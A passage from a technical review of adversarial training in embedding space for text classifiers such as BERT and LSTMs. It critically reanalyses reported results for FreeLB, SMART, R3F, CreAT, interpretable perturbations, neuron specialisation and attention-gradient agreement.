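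*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) also uses geometry to improve robustness, but without adversarial examples. It removes principal components from each text's representation so that no direction is overly dominant, on the hypothesis that this makes the model less sensitive to attacks. The approach resembles Ebrahimi and colleagues' account of dominant words, but it does not show that embedding perturbations have the same effect.

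However, a model can become more robust without any change to its hidden layers. Altinisik and colleagues froze those layers, perturbed only the final CLS vector and trained the classifier on top. On Yelp reviews, BERT's average accuracy under three word-substitution attacks was 8.0% after ordinary training, 10.6% with FreeLB++ and 75.9% with their method. Since the frozen layers' representation of syntax didn't change, better resistance to attacks doesn't by itself show that a model has richer representations.

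## How far perturbations reach into the encoder, and whether random noise works as well

An attack on the embeddings can change the classifier's prediction while barely changing the encoder's output. Suppose the final vector for a review is (1, 0.01, 0) and the classifier's score is 100 times the second number, so the score is 1. A perturbation that moves the vector to (1, −0.01, 0) flips the score to −1, although the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.9998. A perturbation that moves it to (1, 0.01, 1) instead lowers the similarity to 0.71 but leaves the score at 1. A model could learn to resist the first perturbation by changing only its classifier. So before crediting adversarial training with better representations, we should check whether the attacks substantially change the representations and whether random perturbations would work as well.

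### How far the attack moves the encoder's output

In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how far perturbations reach into the encoder. They fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2, MNLI, DREAM (multiple-choice questions about dialogues) and HellaSWAG (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). During the first fifth of training, they recorded the loss on the perturbed text and the cosine similarity between the encoder's output before and after the perturbation, using the lowest similarity among the tokens of each text.

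Adversarial perturbations raised the loss more than random ones on all four tasks. On SST-2 and MNLI they also moved the encoder's output a long way, but on HellaSWAG they moved it no further than random noise did, and on DREAM only slightly further. Adversarial training raised accuracy by 1.2 points on SST-2 and 0.9 on MNLI, but lowered it by 3.4 on HellaSWAG. Wu and colleagues infer that adversarial training helps only when the attack disturbs the encoder, because otherwise the encoder doesn't have to become robust.

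The HellaSWAG result is enough to show that a perturbation can raise the training loss and still make the model worse. But four tasks are too few to establish that more encoder movement goes with larger accuracy gains. If the two were unrelated, the two tasks with the most movement would still have the two largest gains one time in six. The tasks also differ in other ways. SST-2 and MNLI require a label, while DREAM and HellaSWAG require the model to compare several answers.

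DREAM doesn't fit the rule very well either. Wu and colleagues say adversarial training performs badly there, but accuracy rises in their tables from 63.0 to 63.8 in one experiment and to 64.0 in another. That is about the same gain as on MNLI, where the encoder moved much more, though DREAM scores vary by more than half a point between runs.

The lower score on HellaSWAG may simply come from too large an ascent step. FreeLB scored 36.6 there with a step of 0.1 and 39.8 with a step of 0.001, compared with 39.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller step presumably disturbs the encoder even less, yet it removes the harm. The measure of disturbance is also imprecise, because the token that moves most may be one the classifier never reads. And it covers only early training, so it describes the attack rather than the trained encoder.

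### CreAT, an attack aimed at the encoder

CreAT (Contextualized representation-Adversarial Training) adds the encoder's output to the target of the attack. With h(X) as that output and S as cosine similarity, it looks for

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(f(X+\delta),y\big)-\tau\,S\big(h(X),\,h(X+\delta)\big)$$

A larger τ puts more weight on turning the output vectors away from their original directions. At τ = 0, CreAT is ordinary PGD. Like the divergence in virtual adversarial training, the similarity term has zero gradient at δ = 0, so the search has to start from noise.

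The weight update then minimises the average of the ordinary loss and the loss at X + δ\*. This average contains no similarity term, so it doesn't directly penalise changes in the encoder's output. Training only requires that the classifier can still predict the right answer from that output after an attack designed to change it.

In the main comparison, all models are BERT-base and all scores are means of five runs. "PGD" is the same algorithm with τ = 0.

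| Task | Ordinary | FreeLB | SMART | PGD | CreAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 71.6 | 73.1 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| WNUT (names in social media posts) | 48.6 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 49.7 | 49.9 |
| DREAM | 63.0 | 64.1 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| HellaSWAG | 39.4 | 39.8 | 39.2 | 36.0 | 40.5 |
| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 67.0 |
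| RACE (school reading tests) | 65.3 | 62.8 | 63.3 | 63.0 | 68.0 |

CreAT has no advantage on MNLI and QQP, where the older methods already work. It beats all the older methods on the other five tasks, by as much as 4.7 points on RACE. The paper reports an average of 56.4 for FreeLB on these five, slightly above ordinary fine-tuning at 56.3, but FreeLB's individual scores average 56.0, slightly below it.

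An ablation with three runs per model separates the parts of the attack:

| Perturbation | MNLI | DREAM | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Random | 84.1 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Raises the loss (PGD) | 85.2 | 64.0 | 64.9 |
| Moves the encoder's output only | 83.5 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Both (CreAT) | 85.3 | 66.4 | 67.1 |

On MNLI, training with the attack that only moves the encoder's output makes the model 0.8 points worse than training with no attack. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that disturbing the encoder drives the gain, and Wu and colleagues leave the result for future work. The same attack does help on DREAM and AlphaNLI, and combining it with the loss helps more. Perturbing in the direction that raises the loss works clearly better than random noise only on MNLI. The two tie on AlphaNLI, although Wu and colleagues claim that the loss-raising direction wins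 on all three tasks.

Better evidence that CreAT changes the encoder comes from pretraining. Wu and colleagues continued BERT's masked-word training for 100,000 steps with and without attacks, discarded the part that predicts the masked words, and fine-tuned the encoder in the ordinary way, so any difference afterwards must come from the encoder's weights. On HellaSWAG, the encoders scored 42.6 after further ordinary pretraining, 42.7 with FreeLB, 43.1 with PGD and 43.8 with CreAT. On a paraphrase test built by scrambling words, they scored 88.5, 88.2, 89.3 and 90.2, in the same order. FreeLB therefore improved the encoder little if at all, while CreAT improved it modestly. The experiment did not include random noise.

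### R3F: noise with a consistency penalty

Aghajanyan and colleagues had already gone the other way and removed the attack. Their method, R3F, keeps SMART's penalty on changes in the prediction but draws the perturbation z at random:

$$L\big(f(X),y\big)+w\,\ell_s\big(f(X),\,f(X+z)\big)$$

R3F draws each entry of the noise vector z from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.00001 or a uniform one between −0.00001 and 0.00001, so it needs no gradient for the perturbation. The R3F paper counts a backward pass as two forward passes. By that count, an R3F update takes as much compute as four forward passes, compared with three for an ordinary update and six for SMART or FreeLB with one ascent step.

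A variant called R4F also rescales the classifier's weight matrices so that none can stretch a vector. This rules out the classifier with a weight of 100 in the opening example, so a large change in the score would require a large change in the encoder's output. However, R4F didn't improve accuracy, and its median score was below R3F's on six of seven tasks.

The headline comparison flatters R3F, because it sets the best of ten R3F runs beside FreeLB scores that Zhu and colleagues had reported as medians of five. Medians for RoBERTa-large on the GLUE development sets give a fairer picture:

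| Task | Ordinary | FreeLB | SMART | R3F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.8 | 90.6 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| QQP | 92.1 | 92.6 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| RTE | 87.4 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 88.4 |
| QNLI | 92.5 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 91.4 | 83.9 | 91.2 |
| CoLA | 68.4 | 71.1 | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| SST-2 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 96.2 |

R3F leads FreeLB on three tasks and trails on four, and the gap is never more than 0.6 points. It leads SMART on five of seven, but the SMART runs look unreliable. Their median on MRPC is five points below that of ordinary fine-tuning (here, training for longer than usual with a corrected optimiser), and their median on RTE is 89.5, compared with the 92.0 that Jiang and colleagues had published. Aghajanyan and colleagues' results suggest that random noise with a consistency penalty roughly matched FreeLB on these tasks with less computation.

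### Testing for collapse with new classifiers

Aghajanyan and colleagues attribute the gains to less representational collapse, their term for fine-tuning that destroys features useful for other tasks. To measure collapse, they fine-tune RoBERTa on SST-2, freeze the encoder, and train a new linear classifier on its output for each of six other GLUE tasks. If the new classifiers do badly, fine-tuning on SST-2 has discarded features useful for those tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues reject distance from the pretrained vectors as a measure because adding a constant to every vector changes the distance but loses no information.

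Ordinary fine-tuning did worst on every task, SMART did better, and R3F or R4F did best. In a second experiment, one model was fine-tuned on SST-2, QNLI, QQP and RTE in turn, and a new classifier was tested on SST-2 after each stage. Performance declined with ordinary fine-tuning and held up better with R3F and R4F. A third experiment repeated the whole sequence three times, and R4F again held up better. None of these tests included FreeLB.

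A larger replication did not reproduce this result, which would have shown that an encoder can keep its general features without any adversarial direction. Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, fine-tuned BERT-large on each of eight tasks and trained new classifiers for twelve others. The average score was 39.4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 38.5 after R3F, which did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on five of the eight starting tasks. Training on noisy embeddings with the correct labels and no consistency penalty scored 41.7. More than half of that advantage comes from a single starting task, so it is only weak evidence that noise helps, and it does not support the penalty.

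Their geometric measure gives the same result. It takes the matrix of dot products between the vectors of different texts and computes the geometric mean of its five largest eigenvalues, which is small when the vectors lie along only a few directions. For example, eigenvalues of 4 and 4 have a geometric mean of 4, while 7 and 1, which have the same sum, have a geometric mean of 2.6. The measure was 396 for ordinary fine-tuning, 397 for R3F and 481 for plain noise. Longer vectors also raise this number, so it doesn't measure spread alone. Plain noise beat R3F on eleven of the thirteen tasks, usually by a small margin.

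Razdaibiedina and colleagues used one learning rate for every method, which may have disadvantaged R3F. They left out FreeLB and SMART, reasoning that R3F had outperformed both, but the medians don't support that for FreeLB. We don't know how FreeLB would do on the collapse test.

### Is the noise large enough to do anything?

R3F's noise is so small that it may not be what makes the method work. For a 50-token text in RoBERTa-large, the whole vector z has a length of about 0.002, and it points in a random direction. With two classes, the penalty is approximately zᵀFz, where F is the Fisher information of the input and has only one nonzero eigenvalue, λ₁. On average, the squared component of z in that direction is the square of 0.00001, so

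$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_s\big]\approx 10^{-10}\,\lambda_1$$

λ₁ would have to be 100 million for the unweighted penalty to reach even 0.01. The log-odds would then have to change by at least 20,000 per unit of movement in the embeddings, so a FreeLB step of 0.1 could shift them by 2,000.

Measurements by Zhu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned encoders are far less sensitive than that. They attacked RoBERTa-large with 2,000 PGD steps per text, starting from radii slightly above those used in training, and recorded the largest rise in the loss. The median rise for ordinarily fine-tuned models was 0.0005 on RTE, 0.0006 on CoLA and 0.010 on MRPC. FreeLB reduced these to 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.004. The test covered only texts that all the models classified correctly, so it provides little evidence about uncertain cases or early training, but these limits can't easily explain a gap of several orders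 of magnitude.

Dropout is the obvious alternative explanation for the improvement, as it was for SMART. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 but do not say whether the clean and noisy passes dropped the same units. If the units differed, the penalty mostly reduced the effect of dropout rather than that of the noise. If they were the same, the penalty was close to zero, and something else must explain the improvement.

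The size of the plain noise in the replication is also uncertain. Razdaibiedina and colleagues write its distribution as N(0, 0.00001). If 0.00001 is the standard deviation, the noise is as small as R3F's. If it is the variance, the noise added to a 50-token text has a norm of about 0.7, which is larger than any radius FreeLB used on GLUE.

### Comparisons that hold the penalty fixed

The oldest and cleanest test of the adversarial direction used an LSTM. In a control experiment on IMDB reviews, Miyato and colleagues kept the divergence penalty and unlabelled reviews of virtual adversarial training but replaced its perturbation with Gaussian noise. This control is close to R3F, which came four years later and used much smaller noise. With everything else the same, the error rate was 6.78% with Gaussian noise and 5.91% with the adversarial perturbation.

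They found the same order on DBpedia, where all the texts have labels. The error rate was 0.90% for the baseline, 0.85% with noise, 0.79% with adversarial training and 0.76% with virtual adversarial training. Noise achieved nearly half the improvement from adversarial training on DBpedia, but only about a sixth on IMDB.

*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes a system that judges whether syllogisms are logically valid, regardless of how plausible their conclusions are. On English syllogisms with irrelevant premises mixed in, a base-size encoder trained with FreeLB scored 57.53, and so did one trained with a KL-divergence penalty. The KL penalty compares the model's predictions for a simple syllogism and a reworded version of it, without perturbing the embeddings. This result seems to favour the KL penalty, which needs less computation.

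The tie means less than it appears to. Both models had an accuracy of 99.47%, which is consistent with 189 correct answers out of 190, and the scoring formula magnifies small differences at the top of the scale. Without FreeLB, the first configuration scored 45.03 with an accuracy of 97.89%, which would be three more wrong answers. The first configuration also included a squared-error penalty between the simple and reworded versions, so the tie doesn't compare FreeLB by itself with consistency.

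### An experiment to separate the explanations

Most of these studies changed the direction of the perturbation, its size and the training loss at the same time. A crossed design would vary them separately:

| Perturbation | Train on the correct label | Penalise a change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary fine-tuning | Two passes with different dropout masks |
| Random | Plain noise | R3F |
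| Adversarial | PGD, FreeLB | Virtual adversarial training, SMART without its Bregman term |

Each cell would need the same encoder, number of updates and tuning budget, with several runs. In every cell except the dropout-only one, the clean and perturbed passes should use the same dropout mask, so that a penalty for changing the prediction measures only the effect of the perturbation.

The random-noise row needs two versions. The first, the usual control, has the same norm as the attack, but it may do worse only because so little of it lies along the gradient (typically about 1/200 of its norm for a 50-token text in BERT-base). The second should be large enough to move the encoder's output as far as the attack does.

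After training, researchers could apply the same new perturbations to every encoder and measure how far its output moves. They could then freeze each encoder and train new classifiers on its output for other tasks. If the adversarially trained encoders did better on these tests than those trained with either version of the noise, the direction of the adversarial perturbations must have changed the representations. If the dropout-only encoders did just as well, the gains from R3F, and perhaps from SMART, would have little to do with perturbing the embeddings.

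## Word vectors, the words perturbations point to, and individual neurons

Measurements on whole layers can hide what happens to a single word or neuron. A few researchers have studied single words and neurons directly, and found, for example, that "good" and "bad" move apart or that a neuron comes to respond mostly to adjectives. This evidence is more limited, though, because the studies of words used LSTMs and the main neuron study of BERT counted only about 70 words per model.

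### "Good" and "bad" move apart

Miyato and colleagues listed the nearest neighbours of a few words in the embedding tables of their IMDB sentiment classifiers, using cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity).

| | Baseline | Random noise | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of "bad" among the neighbours of "good" | 3 | 6 | 19 | 21 |
| Distance between the two | 0.361 | 0.377 | 0.463 | 0.464 |
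| Rank of "good" among the neighbours of "bad" | 4 | 4 | 36 | 36 |

The ranks change more than the distances. The angle between the two vectors grows from about 50 degrees to about 58, so they are still quite similar.

They start out close because the classifier inherits its embeddings from a language model, which learned to predict the next word. "Good" and "bad" can both fill the gap in "a ___ film", so a language model has little reason to give them very different vectors. A sentiment classifier has to treat them differently, and it can do this in two ways. If z is the log-odds of a positive review, and G is the steepest slope of z on the line between the two embeddings, then

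$$|z(\text{good})-z(\text{bad})|\;\le\;G\,\|x_{\text{good}}-x_{\text{bad}}\|$$

A classifier with a slope of 8 needs vectors only 0.5 apart to produce a difference of 4 in the log-odds. Adversarial training penalises steep slopes. If it halves the slope to 4, the vectors have to be at least 1 apart to produce the same difference. Random noise hardly penalises the slope, which fits the small change in the second column.

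Miyato and colleagues explain the separation slightly differently, saying that adversarial training stops a small change from inverting a sentence's meaning. But their perturbations were probably too short to turn "good" into "bad". A rescaled embedding has a typical length of 16, so a cosine distance of 0.361 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 13.6. The radius of 5 that worked well on IMDB would cover little more than a third of that, even if the whole perturbation fell on one word. The slope argument doesn't depend on the perturbation reaching the other word.

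There is a formal result of this kind for a related method. Wang, Gong and Liu (2019), in *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training*, perturb a language model's output embeddings, the vectors $w_i$ that the model compares with a context vector h to choose the next word. Suppose word i still beats every other word j after the worst perturbation of length ε. Then

$$w_i\cdot h-\varepsilon\|h\|>w_j\cdot h,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon\|h\|<(w_i-w_j)\cdot h\le\|w_i-w_j\|\,\|h\|$$

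and the two vectors must be more than ε apart. This pushes every word away from every other, because a language model has to tell "good" from "great" as well as from "bad".

A sentiment classifier only has to separate words that affect the label differently, and the neighbours of "great" fit this. Its 15 nearest neighbours were closer with the two adversarial methods, at distances of 0.159 to 0.331, than with the baseline and random noise, at 0.244 to 0.399. "Good", a weaker compliment, fell from 3rd to 15th among the neighbours after virtual adversarial training, though this may be because other words moved closer to "great" and not because "good" moved away.

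Miyato and colleagues present these changes as an improvement in the quality of the word embeddings. The changes are an improvement for judging film reviews, but for other tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging, "good" and "bad" should arguably stay close because both are adjectives.

In *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017) trained a bidirectional LSTM tagger with single-step perturbations and measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of words with the same tag. For English, this was 0.359 in the original pretrained vectors, 0.422 after ordinary training and 0.424 after adversarial training. For French, the figures were 0.299, 0.373 and 0.379. They describe the adversarially trained vectors as "cleaner", but nearly all of the increase in similarity came from ordinary training, and English adjectives became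 slightly less similar (0.309 to 0.306).

Larger perturbations had a clearer effect. The English score rose to 0.436 at a perturbation scale of 0.1, ten times the scale that gave the best tagging accuracy, and fell again at 0.5. But the measure compares only words within the same class, so it would also rise if all the vectors in the vocabulary became more alike, even though the classes would be no easier to tell apart.

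It is an open question whether BERT's token embeddings change in the same way. The inequality above holds for any network, but it forces two vectors apart only if the slope falls far enough. FreeLB omits the rescaling, so a BERT model trained with FreeLB could also increase the distances between words by lengthening all its embeddings, which would not change the cosine distances.

### Perturbations that point to words

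An ordinary perturbation has no obvious translation into words. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, made it translatable by letting each embedding move only along the directions to other words. If $x_i$ is the embedding of the word at position i and $w_k$ that of another word in the vocabulary, the direction and the perturbation are

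$$d_k=\frac{w_k-x_i}{\|w_k-x_i\|},\qquad \delta_i=\sum_k \alpha_k\,d_k$$

The algorithm searches for the weights $\alpha$ rather than for $\delta$. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\alpha_k$ is the dot product of the input gradient and $d_k$. This derivative measures how fast the loss rises as the word starts to move towards word $k$. One gradient step then sets the weights in proportion to these derivatives and scales them to the radius. To save computation, Sato and colleagues use only the ten nearest neighbours of each word.

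Suppose a text is the single word "better", whose embedding has three coordinates. Its neighbours "worse" and "best" lie in the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the gradient of the loss is (4, −3, 12). With a radius of 0.5, the ordinary single step gives (0.15, −0.12, 0.46), which mostly points along the third coordinate, where neither neighbour lies. The restricted method drops that coordinate and gives (0.4, −0.3, 0), which moves the embedding towards "worse" and away from "best".

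To first order, the restricted step raises the loss by 2.5 and the ordinary one by 6.5, so the restricted method needs a larger radius to raise the loss by the same amount. Sato and colleagues used a radius of 15 for their restricted method and 5 for the unrestricted ones.

They expected the restriction to reduce accuracy, but in most cases it didn't. All the models in the table are LSTMs. Each pair of numbers gives the result with unrestricted perturbations, then with restricted ones. The first five rows are error rates, and the last is an F-score (higher is better) on essays by learners of English.

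| Dataset | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.05 | 6.12, 6.08 | 5.69, 5.66 |
| Elec (reviews of electronics) | 6.24 | 5.94, 5.58 | 5.66, 5.18 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.36 | 15.84, 14.24 | 14.26, 14.12 |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 12.01 | 10.93, 10.07 | 11.80, 11.68 |
| DBpedia | 0.94 | 0.92, 0.99 | 0.91, 0.93 |
| Grammatical error detection | 39.21 | 42.28, 42.26 | 41.81, 41.88 |

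Pointing perturbations at real words does not guarantee a large gain, and by itself it lowered error only slightly more than random noise did on IMDB. Moving each word's vector towards a randomly chosen neighbour gave an error rate of 6.69%, compared with 6.74% for random noise. Moving it only in the single best direction gave 6.64%.

The examples look convincing. The method pushed "better" towards "worse" in a positive review, and "practise" towards "play" in a learner's sentence where "play" was the correct word. Sato and colleagues also matched each unrestricted perturbation to the word whose direction fit it best, and the results made no sense: "practise" was matched to "UNFORTUNETELY", and the end-of-text marker to "Analyze".

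However, this comparison favours the restricted method, which chooses from ten near neighbours of the original word. These tend to be related to the original, whereas an unrestricted perturbation can be translated into any word in the vocabulary. Choosing the best match from the same ten neighbours would probably have made the unrestricted perturbations look more sensible too.

Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, object that a mixture of ten directions, some with negative weights, is still hard to interpret. Their method starts from the ordinary perturbation and projects each word's part onto the one neighbour direction that fits it best. In the example with "better", (0.15, −0.12, 0.46) becomes (0.15, 0, 0), which points only towards "worse". The method then keeps the perturbations for just the quarter of words where they are largest.

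On IMDB, the pretrained LSTM reached 92.69% accuracy without perturbations, 93.58% with either the unrestricted method or that of Sato and colleagues, and 93.54% with the sparse method. Each figure is the best of at least five runs. The sparse method keeps nearly all the gain while perturbing far fewer words.

Barham and Feizi also used a language model to measure how natural the perturbed reviews were. Its perplexity, which is higher for less probable text, was 117.93 on the original reviews. It rose by 4.60 with unrestricted perturbations, by 5.93 with the method of Sato and colleagues, and by 1.09 with the sparse method. But 1.09 is about a quarter of 4.60, roughly what one would expect from perturbing a quarter of the words, so the smaller increase is weak evidence that the individual changes are more natural.

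The least realistic perturbations gave accuracy as good as the most realistic ones, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that more realistic adversarial examples regularise better. Within its own method, though, perturbing fewer words tended to give better accuracy.

"Towards 'worse'" describes only the direction of a perturbation. Barham and Feizi note that with all three methods, the perturbed vectors usually stay closer to the original word than to any other, which makes it more plausible that the original label still applies.

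A readable perturbation does show which nearby word would raise the model's loss fastest. Sato and colleagues used this to find real errors. They took the word with the largest perturbation and replaced it with the neighbour the perturbation pointed towards. In one negative review, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" made the classifier label the review positive.

None of this shows that training on readable perturbations makes a model easier to interpret. The algorithm can only produce readable words, and anyone could run the same search on an ordinarily trained classifier. To show an effect of training, researchers would have to compute the same kind of perturbation for a model trained each way and compare the results. The model in the "this" to "that" example had been trained on such perturbations and still reacted to a meaningless change.

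### Neurons and parts of speech

A neuron here is one coordinate of a hidden representation. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared neurons in BERT models trained with and without embedding perturbations. They concluded that adversarially trained models generalise better because their neurons are "more specialized".

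They tested two kinds of embedding-space training: PGD-AT, which uses the correct labels, and LDS (local distribution smoothness), a form of virtual adversarial training. Both computed the perturbation in three steps and limited its length to 0.003, which is 50 to 200 times smaller than FreeLB's radii on GLUE. As with SMART, it's unclear whether such small perturbations can have much effect.

To find the neurons for a part of speech, they used a method from Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*. The method trains a linear classifier to predict each word's tag from its hidden vector, minimising

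$$-\sum_i\log P_\theta(\text{tag}_i\mid h_i)+\lambda_1\|\theta\|_1+\lambda_2\|\theta\|_2^2$$

Elastic net regularization combines the lasso and ridge penalties, so the classifier relies mostly on a few neurons but can still share weight among correlated ones. For each tag, the method then ranks neurons by the absolute value of their weights.

Altinisik and colleagues took the top five neurons for each tag, listed the words in the test data that activated them most, and counted how many of those words had the tag. The counts for the eight tags they report are:

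| Tag | Ordinary BERT | LDS | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 2 of 15 (13%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Comparative adjective | 3 of 9 (33%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Modal verb | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Past-tense verb | 5 of 5 (100%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Colon or semicolon | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Third-person singular verb | 4 of 10 (40%) | 7 of 9 (78%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
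| Adverb | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| "-ing" verb | 10 of 12 (83%) | 14 of 18 (78%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |

The matches total 33 of 71 words for ordinary BERT, 40 of 76 for LDS and 48 of 73 for PGD-AT. PGD-AT does better on six tags and worse on two. If each tag were equally likely to go either way, PGD-AT would do better on six or more of the eight about one time in seven. The pooled totals are weaker evidence than they look, because words that activate the same neuron are not independent. The table also covers only eight of the 45 tags in the Penn Treebank, the collection of news text that the models were trained on.

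The fall from 100% to 0% for past-tense verbs may come from the ranking method, which ignores the sign of a weight. A neuron that strongly indicates that a word is *not* in the past tense therefore ranks as high as one that indicates that it is, but the words that activate the first neuron most would not be past-tense verbs. For PGD-AT, the listed words were "expire", "face", "become", "exist" and "disagree", all verbs in their base form. A neuron could be highly specialised for base forms and still score 0%.

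The meaning inferred from a neuron's top words can also depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT's last layer. One neuron seemed to respond to song titles in Quora questions, but to dates or historical events in Wikipedia text. Annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons they examined, but each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. They found patterns about as often (82%) for random directions in the same space.

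Counting words with a known tag is more objective than looking for patterns by eye. However, Altinisik and colleagues took all their words from one collection, and the match rates could differ on film reviews.

In Altinisik and colleagues' other test, a linear model that predicted tags from only the ten highest-ranked neurons scored 34.2% for ordinary BERT, 38.6% for LDS and 35.3% for PGD-AT. They call both adversarial results significantly higher, but they give no measure of variation between runs, and the gain for PGD-AT is only 1.1 points. LDS also scored higher than PGD-AT here, whereas PGD-AT had the more specialised neurons according to the match rates.

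Ten neurons may be too few for this ranking to be reliable. Dalvi and colleagues found in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* that recurrent networks spread information about open categories such as verbs over many more neurons than closed ones such as determiners. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared ranking methods on multilingual BERT in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. For small sets of neurons, the linear classifier often did better with neurons chosen by another method than with those from its own ranking. A gap of a few points between models could therefore mean that the ranking picked better neurons in one of them, rather than that the information was more concentrated there.

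Antverg and Belinkov also found that the neurons that best predict a property are not always the ones the model uses. Layer-level probes have the same limitation. Altinisik and colleagues describe their ten-neuron test as an ablation, but it removes neurons only from the input of a new classifier. Dalvi and colleagues also ran a more direct version, setting neurons to zero inside the original network and measuring how much worse it performed its own task.

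The model's size is also uncertain. According to the paper's limitations section, all the experiments used BERT-small, but the tables label the baseline with a subscript B, which suggests BERT-base.

The most serious problem is that the neuron findings and the accuracy gains come from different models. Altinisik and colleagues measured generalisation on sentiment, where PGD-AT raised accuracy from 93.49% to 93.80% on IMDB and from 85.27% to 86.59% on a smaller set of film reviews. They considered sentiment unsuitable for analysing single words, so they fine-tuned new models on part-of-speech tagging and examined their neurons. The specialisation they found can't explain the sentiment results unless the same change happened in the sentiment models, which they didn't test.

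The results for LDS make the link less likely. It had the highest score with ten neurons and a better overall match rate than ordinary BERT, but its accuracy on IMDB was slightly lower (93.24%). When trained on the smaller set of film reviews and tested on Yelp reviews, it scored 81.80%, compared with 87.06% for ordinary BERT.

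## Attention weights compared with gradients and human rationales

An attention layer gives every word a weight, and readers may interpret the most heavily weighted words as the reason for a prediction. In *Attention Meets Perturbations*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) examined whether adversarial training makes this interpretation more reliable. Their own methods perturb the attention layer, but they also trained models on perturbed word embeddings for comparison, so their results show the effect of embedding perturbations alone, although only in recurrent networks.

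### One attention layer, six kinds of training

The model is a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions and produces a hidden vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer scores these vectors, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average:

$$s_t=c^\top\tanh(Wh_t+b),\qquad a=\mathrm{softmax}(s),\qquad h=\sum_t a_t h_t$$

The classifier sees only h. For tasks with two texts, the score also depends on the second text. Kitada and Iyatomi compared six kinds of training:

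| Name | What it perturbs | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Nothing | None |
| Word AT | Word embeddings | Raises the loss |
| Word iAT | Word embeddings | Raises the loss, using only directions to other words |
| Attention RP | Attention scores | Random |
| Attention AT | Attention scores | Raises the loss |
| Attention iAT | Attention scores | Raises the loss, using differences between scores |

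Word AT is the single-step method of Miyato and colleagues, and Word iAT is the readable version by Sato and colleagues.

Attention iAT is supposed to widen the gaps between words. For word t, it collects the differences between $s_t$ and all the other scores in a vector, scales this to a vector $d_t$ of length one, and adds $\alpha_t\cdot d_t$ to the score. A gradient step determines $\alpha_t$. However, if $\gamma_t$ is the gradient of the loss for the score $s_t$, the gradient for $\alpha_t$ is $\gamma_t d_t$. A step of length ε from α = 0 therefore changes the score by

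$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\gamma_t\,(d_t\cdot d_t)}{\|\gamma\|}=\varepsilon\,\frac{\gamma_t}{\|\gamma\|}$$

which is the same perturbation as in Attention AT. A score is a single number that can only go up or down, so there is no direction to restrict. Any difference between the two methods must come from something else, such as a different starting point for α, the choice of ε, or chance.

### Measuring agreement with gradients

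Kitada and Iyatomi measure a word's importance as the absolute value of the derivative of the output with respect to the word's entry in its one-hot vector. By the chain rule, this is the absolute value of gradient-times-input, not token saliency. It is a reasonable choice for an LSTM, where gradient-times-input did well at finding planted shortcuts. They then compute the Pearson correlation between the attention weights and these scores across the words of a text.

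The measured agreement between attention weights and gradients depends heavily on the choice of correlation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) used Kendall's τ, which compares only how the two measures rank the words, and found an average of about 0.1 on posts about baseball and hockey from 20 Newsgroups. Kitada and Iyatomi, who adopted their model and tasks, report a Pearson correlation of 0.891 for the same kind of model on this task. If one word in a hundred has a high value on both measures and the rest are close to zero in random order, Pearson's correlation is high and Kendall's is near zero. Kitada and Iyatomi chose Pearson's because the ranking of unimportant words is mostly noise.

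These are the correlations for all ten tasks:

| Task | Vanilla | Word AT | Word iAT | Attention RP | Attention AT | Attention iAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 0.652 | 0.647 | 0.643 | 0.531 | 0.852 | 0.876 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.788 | 0.838 | 0.839 | 0.628 | 0.819 | 0.861 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.891 | 0.892 | 0.893 | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.897 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.822 | 0.813 | 0.809 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 0.891 |
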